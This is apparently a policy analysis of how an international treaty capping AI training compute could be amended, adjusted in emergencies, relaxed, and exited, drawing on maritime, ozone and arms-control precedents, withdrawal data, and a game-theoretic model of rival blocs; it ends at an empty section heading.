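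Amending a treaty also takes more acceptances as more states join. Under a two-thirds rule, a treaty that started with fourteen ratifications and has grown to sixty members needs forty acceptances to change. The IMO's own founding convention still requires two-thirds of members to accept an amendment. One amendment adopted in November 1991 took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's legal database entry *Amendments to the IMO Convention* (1991). Another, adopted in November 1993, took nine years to take effect, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*.

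### Silence as consent

The IMO's remedy was tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object before then. Under the 1974 safety convention, amendments to most of the technical annexes count as accepted after two years, a period that a committee can shorten to one year. An amendment is blocked if more than a third of the members object, or if the objecting members own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

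An objecting government may be able to avoid being bound even if the amendment goes ahead. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a clause under which governments that do not accept an amendment are not bound by it. Tacit acceptance of this kind still rests on consent, but a government has to act to stay out, so joining is a slightly larger commitment. American senators might also dislike a procedure that lets a President accept new duties by saying nothing, and could make their consent to the treaty conditional on a say in later changes.

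Tacit acceptance works well for changes that few governments oppose. It met resistance when IMO members tried to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge those that missed it. Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and met again in October to adopt it. According to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, the United States and Saudi Arabia tried to require explicit acceptance instead, and the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs and sanctions.

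The choice of procedure could have determined whether the framework took effect. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, explains that the draft's fixed dates were based on it taking effect by tacit acceptance in 2027. Under explicit acceptance, it would probably have started much later, if at all. Members passed a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year without ever voting on the procedure. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay.

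The next attempt ended on 4 December 2026, again without adoption. Members agreed only on an outline for a new text, which would take effect in 2029. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The outline is weaker than the original because it drops the two-tier system of targets for the time being and would let shipping companies invest in green projects instead of paying into a fund (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*).

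When silence will later count as consent, opponents of a change have a strong reason to block its adoption. A lower cap on AI training would resemble the Net-Zero Framework more than a new lifeboat rule. Tacit acceptance might therefore work better for changing an AI agreement's minor definitions than for changing its central limit.

### Adjustments that bind every member

The ozone treaty's members gave up more control. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets them "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, in these steps:

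1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting.
2. The members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, the proposal passes with two-thirds of the votes, provided that it also has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it.

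Members have adjusted the Montreal Protocol in seven rounds, from 1990 to 2018. The original text required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop almost all use from 1996.

The table shows how much the computation needed for a given AI system would fall while members waited for each kind of change, if it kept falling by a factor of three each year.

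| Procedure | Delay after adoption | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by two-thirds of members (IMO amendment of 1993) | 9 years | About 20,000-fold |
| Tacit acceptance (IMO) | 18 to 24 months | 5- to 9-fold |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | About 6 months | 1.7-fold |

Adjustment is the fastest of these procedures but also the most demanding, because a state has to agree in advance to limits that it has not seen and may later vote against. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by allowing adjustments only for chemicals it already listed. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which members have to ratify, so the phase-down of HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment.

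The voting rule also protected members, though which members it protected changed over time. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which favoured the largest users. The 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so developing countries could together block an adjustment. Members made this change at the same meeting where they agreed to set up the fund for developing countries. Without the new rule, China and India would have joined a treaty whose limits the rich members could tighten over their objections.

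An AI agreement could restrict adjustments in a similar way by setting a range. Members might agree when they join that a qualified majority can move the cap anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and that going lower requires ratification. On the threefold trend, the cap would reach the bottom of that range in about two years. A wider range would last longer, but governments would have to accept more in advance. Members could also write a schedule of yearly reductions into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs, and use adjustments only to correct the schedule if the trend changed.

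### Thirty-day emergency changes

Some changes could not wait six months. If researchers found a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computation, a cap on computation could suddenly become nearly useless. When waiting would pose a security risk, the draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency lets the agency's director-general immediately change the computation thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers and the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's council approves it. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

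A state can probably tolerate a month's interruption more easily than an official with permanent power over its companies. But the safeguard is weaker than it looks. Ten of the council's fifteen members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough to make a change last, and the change then binds every member of the treaty. The article that creates the power also does not prohibit reissuing the same order after it lapses. A government wary of the agency would want that gap closed before ratifying.

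Members would also have to give such changes effect in domestic law. A court could not easily punish a researcher for exceeding a limit that changed the day before, unless domestic law already referred to the agency's current rules. Legislators may hesitate to give a foreign official's decisions legal force, even for thirty days.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Members could also write a duty into the treaty and let another body decide when it takes effect. Scholefield and colleagues proposed such a "conditional AI safety treaty" in March 2025. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise a computation threshold. Developers that exceeded it would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

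This could attract governments that disagree about the danger. A government that thinks the fears are exaggerated can expect the pause never to be needed, while one that takes them seriously gets a commitment in advance. The governments would disagree again when the institutes had to make a finding, but by then both would be bound.

Who makes the finding therefore matters a great deal. The institutes belong to national governments, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests may be open only to the institute of the developer's home country. Other members would then have to trust the American institute's verdict on American models. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The proposal does not specify what happens when institutes disagree.

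The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues also leaves unclear whether a pause is required when the institutes cannot determine if a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, but the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does. They may often be unable to show either, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They suggest that developers might have to prove that risks stay below a numerical limit, and cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A limit agreed in advance would give a hesitant state a better idea of what it was accepting, but nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of an AI that precisely.

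### Finke's conditions for relaxing limits

States will also want to know when the limits will end. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. His July 2026 paper considers "relaxation conditions", which would trigger an increase in the cap. He judges them by four criteria, in this order of importance:

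- Accuracy: meeting the condition should show that the risks really have fallen, even if companies are trying hard to meet it without making AI safer.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state should have a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Verifiability: all members should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

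The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, he would expect the last three criteria to matter more. These are his ratings of the main candidates:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
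| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have progressed | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members specify the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Some of these conditions are open to manipulation. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause incidents. If lifting the limits required a global project that included a particular state, that state could keep them in place by refusing to take part.

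Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but somebody has to judge it. Members could ask a council of experts, for example, whether lifting the limits would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Finke gives two reasons a state might distrust the answer. The state may weigh the dangers differently, perhaps worrying more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping human control, and the member states as a group may be more or less cautious than the experts. A government that foresees either problem will see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and be less willing to join. Narrower questions would leave the council less discretion. Members could list technical problems in advance, such as proving mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, but they would still have to agree that solving those problems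 was enough.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them, and the members would then have to agree to its proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The plan is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set any limits, but here the limits would come first.

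This should make joining easier, since no state has to accept the experts' conditions in advance. It also favours the member least worried about AI, because extending the limits requires agreement and that member can refuse and let them expire. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen subset of members could be enough for the next phase, but a leading AI state would surely insist on being in that subset.

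A fixed cap would also loosen in effect during those five years, without members deciding to loosen it. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap. If the threefold trend continued, a cap of 10^24 operations would, by the end, allow systems that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start. The cap would probably slow the trend by making experiments smaller, but members that wanted to keep AI at its present level would still need a way to tighten the limit while they discussed how to relax it.

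### Reservations and opt-outs

Reservations let a state join an agreement without accepting all of it. They can bring in more members, but some of those members will have fewer obligations. Under the general law of treaties, a reservation also releases other members from the same obligation toward the state that made it. If the United States exempted its military training runs from a cap, China would not owe the United States any restraint on its own military runs. A reservation needs every member's acceptance if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented only because the others accepted all of it. A cap agreed between the leading AI states would probably fall under that rule.

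Drafters can instead write exemptions into the text, as the Council of Europe did for defence and national security. Governments then know in advance what the others are excused from. But the exemptions also cover states that would have joined without them, whereas a reservation excuses only the state that makes it and others in their dealings with that state. Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models. Exempting those models might persuade more governments to join, but a developer could then avoid the limits by moving its training run into a defence programme.

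How much an opt-out harms the other members depends on which state uses it and which obligation it covers. The other members lose little if a state with no frontier developers opts out of the auditing rules, at least until a developer moves there. But if China or the United States opts out of a lower cap, its companies can build the systems that everyone else has given up. An AI agreement could therefore allow opt-outs from duties such as training foreign engineers, but not from the cap or from inspections.

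Later reductions in the cap could follow the shipping rule, with objections weighed by advanced chips instead of tonnage. A reduction would bind every member unless those holding a set share of the chips objected by a deadline. If that share were low enough, the United States and China could each block a reduction, which would make the agreement easier for them to join. But the old cap would stay in force whenever either objected, and it would allow more capable models as training methods improved.

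## The law and record of leaving treaties

A government that dislikes a new limit but cannot block it may still be able to leave the agreement. Whether and how quickly it can leave depends first on the treaty's text. Where the treaty has no rule on leaving, the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules, which are fairly strict.

### When a state may leave

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the members consent. A state that tries to leave without meeting either condition normally remains a member in law, so it breaches the treaty when it stops complying. A departing state must leave the whole treaty unless the text or the other members allow otherwise, so it can't, for example, reject inspections and keep the trade benefits.

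Some treaties have no provision on leaving. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that members cannot leave these treaties unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A member leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise within the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no exit clause should last until all its members agreed to end it, with exceptions for a few kinds such as alliances and trade treaties. Humphrey Waldock later preferred to list the treaties that states could leave (alliances, technical cooperation agreements and treaties that set up international organisations) and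 those they could not (peace treaties, disarmament treaties and boundary settlements). The final text contains neither list and does not explain what "the nature of the treaty" means. An AI treaty with no exit clause that capped training and set up an agency to monitor the cap would fit both of Waldock's lists, because the cap resembles disarmament and the agency would be an international organisation.

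In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant, decided that North Korea could not leave. They reasoned that the drafters had omitted the clause on purpose, since they put one in the covenant's optional protocol, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country. The UN Secretary-General reached the same conclusion under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which required every other member's consent. Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea seems to have given way, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee.

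Other states have left organisations whose founding treaties did not provide for withdrawal. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years, accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part for a while, and paid some of the dues they had missed. Some scholars treat these returns as proof that the law forbids such exits. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, concludes instead that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

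A member can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined, but Article 62 makes this difficult. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the members' consent, and the change must radically transform what the member still has to do. The members must not have foreseen the change, and a member cannot rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that the most likely example for AI would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members. But people who draft AI treaties already discuss that danger, so a member would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen.

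The rules on breach are more useful to a worried member. If one side of a two-member treaty commits a material breach, Article 60 lets the other end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other members can do so only if they all agree, but any one of them can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to carrying out the treaty. A secret training run far above an agreed cap would probably qualify, because members that kept to the cap could fall behind for good. The law therefore does not require a state to keep restraining itself after a rival has stopped, even if the treaty has no exit clause. The state would still have to prove the breach, and under Article 65 it must normally notify the other members and wait three months for objections.

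### What a leaver still owes

Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a state's future duties under the treaty from the day it takes effect, but does not affect rights and obligations that have already arisen. The state must comply in full throughout the notice period, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed as a member. When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the Inter-American Commission kept its power to hear complaints about the government's earlier acts. A state that leaves also stays bound by any customary law that imposes the same duties as the treaty.

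Drafters can make obligations continue after a state decides to leave. Helfer notes that many bilateral investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, a state that gives notice during a conflict stays bound until peace has been concluded. But Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not require a departing state to return what it gained through membership, so if the members of an AI agreement wanted chips returned, they would have to write that into the text.

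### The "extraordinary events" clause

Most withdrawal clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. The state sends the treaty's depositary a letter of two or three paragraphs, and its membership ends after a notice period, usually six or twelve months. Some treaties also forbid notice in the first few years. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred notice for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under President Biden after 107 days outside the agreement.

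Arms control treaties set stricter written conditions for leaving. Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows a member to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events in that notice.

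The word "decides" makes the withdrawing state the only judge of whether events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they threaten the state's own supreme interests. The legal scholar Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972 how much a similar clause in that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left to the withdrawing state. Other members can call its reasons absurd, but the clause gives them no power to reject those reasons.

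The clause still has some value. A government has to make its case for leaving in public, which may be embarrassing if the case is weak, and the other members get three months to bargain or prepare. The NPT's drafters also limited the original commitment to twenty-five years from 1970, and the members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### How often states leave

Helfer built a database of withdrawals from records kept by the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and others. From 1945 to 2004, states left multilateral treaties 1,547 times and ratified them 32,021 times, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. The exits were concentrated in a few treaties. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The share was higher among older treaties, reaching 14% for those concluded in the first five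 years after the war. Relative to the growing total of ratifications, the rate of exit held steady or fell slightly over the last fifty years of the period.

Many of these exits had little political importance. Governments sometimes withdraw from obsolete treaties, and joining a revised labour or shipping convention can automatically end a state's membership of the old one. But the count omits threats to leave, withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect, and departures from treaties with no exit clause, such as Indonesia's from the United Nations.

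In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied what treaties allow rather than what states do, using a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's published treaties. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause. That is about 86 agreements, the number whose notice periods Finke uses for comparison. Four months' notice is at the 28th percentile of the 86, so most require longer. Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods where members had stronger incentives to break their promises, as one would expect if negotiators think about exit rather than just copying old clauses.

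Nearly all the human rights agreements in the sample had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the sampled agreements have only two members, so the averages may not apply to large treaties. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90% of them.

The most recent evidence concerns organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise a dataset they compiled for a 2025 book from a news database, supplemented with the organisations' archives. Across 534 organisations and 198 countries, they found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They also found 101 suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out, usually temporarily. Withdrawals have not become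 more common in recent years, even though there are more organisations to leave.

About half of the states that withdrew later came back, and by one calculation governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore see withdrawal mainly as a hard form of bargaining. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It then won lower costs and cancelled the notice before it took effect.

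Governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences diverge from those of other members, or when they are losing power and expect to bargain from a weaker position later. A leading AI state might therefore be most tempted to threaten to leave while its lead is shrinking. Populist governments have not left at a higher rate, and organisations with more authority have not lost more members. The second finding is mildly encouraging for designers of a strict AI agreement, although the states most hostile to strict organisations may never have joined them.

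An organisation usually survives a withdrawal. The risk of collapse rises when a founding member leaves, and a powerful state's exit makes others more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. But losing an economically powerful member can also help an organisation survive, perhaps because the remaining members agree more. Leaving also hurts the state that withdraws, because investors and other governments come to see its promises as less reliable.

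The dataset covers only bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. This leaves out most arms control agreements, where one departure can matter far more than in a body that sets postal rates.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing for the political science website Good Authority, count only six formal intergovernmental organisations among the 66. Most of the others are forums, funds and programmes. A few, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members, so the United States has no membership to withdraw from.

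Six is still a large number for the United States, which had previously left eighteen organisations in its history and never more than two in a year. It belongs to about ninety, so the order covered roughly 7% of its memberships. The list includes the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The order did not include the United Nations itself, where the United States has a veto, NATO, where it has great military weight, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

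That choice weakly supports the idea that a leading state stays in organisations where its vote counts, and so the case for the special voting terms that AI proposals offer the United States. The support is weak because those organisations are also the most useful to Washington for other reasons.

Some of the withdrawals may be reversed. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Given this record, other governments have reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would outlast the next change of president, but also reason to let the United States rejoin an agreement it has left.

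### Four exits from security agreements

Ahlström observes in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that the circumstances in which a state may leave a treaty have become an especially controversial part of arms control. Four cases show how withdrawal clauses work when a government no longer wants a treaty's limits.

#### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to two suspect sites, it gave notice that it was leaving, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it needed to wait only one more day. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for suspending a notice and resuming it almost ten years later. The other members have never settled whether North Korea is still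 a member, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it had a reactor and spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium for the bomb it tested in 2006. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving the NPT. This restated existing law and did not lead to the recovery of any plutonium. Even three months' notice would have been too short, because North Korea had done much of the preparation while it was a member.

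#### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that each country would remain vulnerable to retaliation and less tempted to strike first. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. His government argued that terrorists or hostile states might acquire long-range missiles and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself. No such attack had happened, but the withdrawal clause let the United States decide for itself that a change in the threat amounted to "extraordinary events".

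Because the treaty had only two members, the American withdrawal ended it for both. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had not yet entered into force. But the two countries had signed another arms treaty only three weeks earlier, so the withdrawal seemed to have done little harm at the time. The harm may have come later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, though he had other reasons to want them and to blame Washington.

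#### The United States and the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The American government treated the deal as a political commitment, so treaty law did not prevent President Trump from ending American participation in May 2018. At the time, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

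The other governments stayed in, but they could not replace what Iran had lost. American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so large European firms pulled out even though their governments supported the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against an agreed ceiling of 3.67%. When one member supplies most of the benefit, its exit can wreck an agreement for the others. An AI agreement that relied on American chips and models would have the same weakness.

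The United States also lost some of its legal standing by leaving the deal. In 2020 it tried to restore UN sanctions through a procedure reserved for the deal's participants. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mainly because the United States was no longer a participant.

#### Russia and New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, with inspections and regular data exchanges. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia relied on the general law of treaties, alleging an American breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

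When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped supplying data and did not let inspectors back in. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty formally remained in force until it expired in February 2026, although for its last three years neither side could check the other in the way it provided for. A member can therefore stop the cooperation that matters most without giving notice or leaving. An AI cap would be nearly worthless without inspection, so suspension could do as much damage as withdrawal.

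### Does easy exit help or hurt?

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance against an agreement that turns out badly. The clause should bring in more members, because a government with doubts is more likely to join if it can leave. That government may also accept deeper obligations, because it can leave if they prove to be a mistake. And if compliance becomes too burdensome, a state that can leave openly has less reason to stay and cheat.

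Once a treaty is in force, a state that can leave easily may do so, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Other members will expect this and invest less in the agreement. A government will hesitate to close a military AI programme if its rival can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

Easy exit also favours powerful states, because other members will concede much more to keep them, even if all members have the same right to leave. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the earlier world trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept all the new obligations or lose their trade terms with the two largest markets.

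Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested part of the argument on 619 environmental treaties. They recorded how much notice of withdrawal each treaty required and statistically modelled which states signed which treaties, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, which goes against the simplest version of the case for easy exit. Governments seem to value being able to leave, but also some assurance that others can't leave suddenly.

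The finding rests on few treaties, because only about 2% of the 619, or roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice. Another 34% required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, and the rest gave no period. The study also mainly measures whether states signed treaties, not whether they ratified them. Peacock and colleagues found that states preferred the kinds of clause they had signed before, and suggest that officials like what is familiar. If so, governments may weigh exit terms less carefully than the theory assumes.

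The claim that states accept deeper obligations when they can leave has even less support. None of these datasets measures this, and it would be hard to measure because negotiators choose the obligations and the exit terms together.

Most states that join treaties stay, and many that leave return, so the general record gives little reason to fear that exit clauses will empty treaties. But a low average withdrawal rate is less reassuring for a treaty that needs particular members. Suppose each ratification had a 4.8% chance of ending in withdrawal, as Helfer's totals imply, and states decided independently. A treaty that depended on two members would lose at least one of them about 9% of the time, and a treaty that depended on six would lose at least one about 26% of the time. The risk for an AI treaty could be higher, because the incentive to leave would grow with the value of the technology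 and one exit could set off others.

On this evidence, an agreement that depends on a few states should probably include a right to leave but make it slow to use. Omitting the right would not reliably keep states in. In 2005 the United States withdrew from a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over consular rights, even though the protocol had no exit clause. The American withdrawal letter gave no notice period.

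## How an AI agreement could handle exit

Drafters who want a slow exit from an AI agreement must decide how long it should take and what a state must do before it leaves. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb more than three years after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state that left an AI agreement with a large stock of working chips could train a forbidden model within months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team regards departing members as an outsized risk because the members of its proposed coalition would hold most of the world's AI hardware.

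The other members' reaction to a departure could do as much damage as the departure itself. MIRI's team expects the remaining members to sabotage a project that races for superintelligence. But if they have their own chips and doubt they can stop the project, they may abandon the agreement and race too, and a government that foresees this has a reason to leave first.

### How much suspicion it takes

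*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on security hardware for AI chips, models this choice for two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning a race is worth W, and losing the race is worth 0. If one bloc secretly breaks the agreement, the other joins the race as soon as it finds out. The race then has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Breaking it first pays only if

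W × (1 − d) × p > 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, the first bloc to break the agreement needs a better than 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, a 56% chance is enough. Breaking the agreement is never worthwhile, even for a bloc certain to win, if d is greater than 1 − 1/W, which is a third when W is 1.5 and a half when W is 2. The 10% is a rough guess, based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

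This condition assumes that each bloc trusts the other to stay. With the same values, a little distrust is enough to upset the agreement. Suppose the first to leave has a 70% chance of winning. Leaving first is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945, slightly less than the 1 from staying in a secure agreement, while leaving second is worth only 0.405. If a bloc thinks there is a probability q that its rival will leave first, its expected value from staying is 1 − 0.595q. Leaving first is therefore better once q is above about 9%.

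If the first to leave had only a 55% chance of winning, a bloc would still do better to stay until its suspicion reached about 66%. An exit rule can therefore make an agreement more stable by reducing the advantage of leaving first, even if it can't prevent anyone from leaving.

### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends four months' notice for a member that leaves because of extraordinary events. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a lagging outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Four months is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, though the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take twelve. If the members give notice on the day construction starts, the limit stops applying to them by the time the outsider can begin training.

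Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, leaving takes twelve months. During that year the departing state must help the treaty's technical body and members of its Executive Council certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must either move its chip-making machines and every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalent chips to a place abroad that the council approves, or make them permanently useless. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has almost the same clause, but puts an international agency in charge.

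Finke's four-month period protects members from an outsider that is catching up, so it must be short enough to let them respond. The twelve-month period protects the remaining members from a member that leaves, so it must be long enough to dismantle that member's hardware. If members had to wait twelve months to respond to an outsider, one that began training in the fourth month would have an eight-month start. If a member could leave after four months with all its chips, it could spend those months preparing its training run.

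The two proposals also assume different things about outsiders. Finke's figure applies if members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's chip purchases, while the MIRI draft relies on export controls and, as a last resort, force. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships. But that treaty allowed exit after about fourteen years with two years' notice, and it ended when Japan gave notice, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no exit.

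If an outsider came close to the agreement's limit, the agreement could let members suspend the limit for everyone after four months, so that nobody would have to leave. A member that wanted to leave for any other reason would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its chips. It would be hard to decide when an outsider was close enough to justify a suspension, because a leading AI state would want to judge that for itself.

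War is another hard case, because a government at war may be especially keen to escape a limit on military technology. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also requires twelve months' notice, keeps a departing member bound until any armed conflict it is fighting has ended. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so its exit rule is weak evidence of what a leading AI state would accept.

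### A timeline for leavers

The effect of each period depends on what the leaver owns. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and wants to carry out a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. That is 300 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The run would take

3 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 million seconds,

or about 87 days. Suppose also that a new data centre takes four to twelve months to build. The table counts months from the day the state gives notice.

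| What the departing member does | Its obligations end | It can start the run | The run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its chips, four months' notice | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Has no chips, buys them on giving notice, four months' notice | 4 | 4 to 12 | 7 to 15 |
| Keeps its chips, twelve months' notice | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Surrenders its chips, twelve months' notice, then finds a seller | 12 | 16 to 24 | 19 to 27 |
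| Keeps its chips and ignores the notice period | 4 or 12 | 0 | 3 |

A state that surrendered its chips would need a supplier willing to replace them. If the members' export controls held, it would have to build its own chip industry, which could take many years. Taking the chips therefore delays a departing state far more than lengthening the notice period does. As the last row shows, a state that has its chips at home and is willing to break its word can finish the run before either notice period ends.

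When one member gives notice that it will leave, a rival that gives notice the same day can leave on the same date, but each month the rival's government spends deciding puts it a month behind. This is true whether the notice period is four months or twelve. Drafters could remove the delay by allowing any other member to leave on the same date as the first. This would make it easier for one departure to lead to all the others, but it would also remove most of the advantage of leaving first, so fewer governments might want to do so.

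### Is certified exit still a right?

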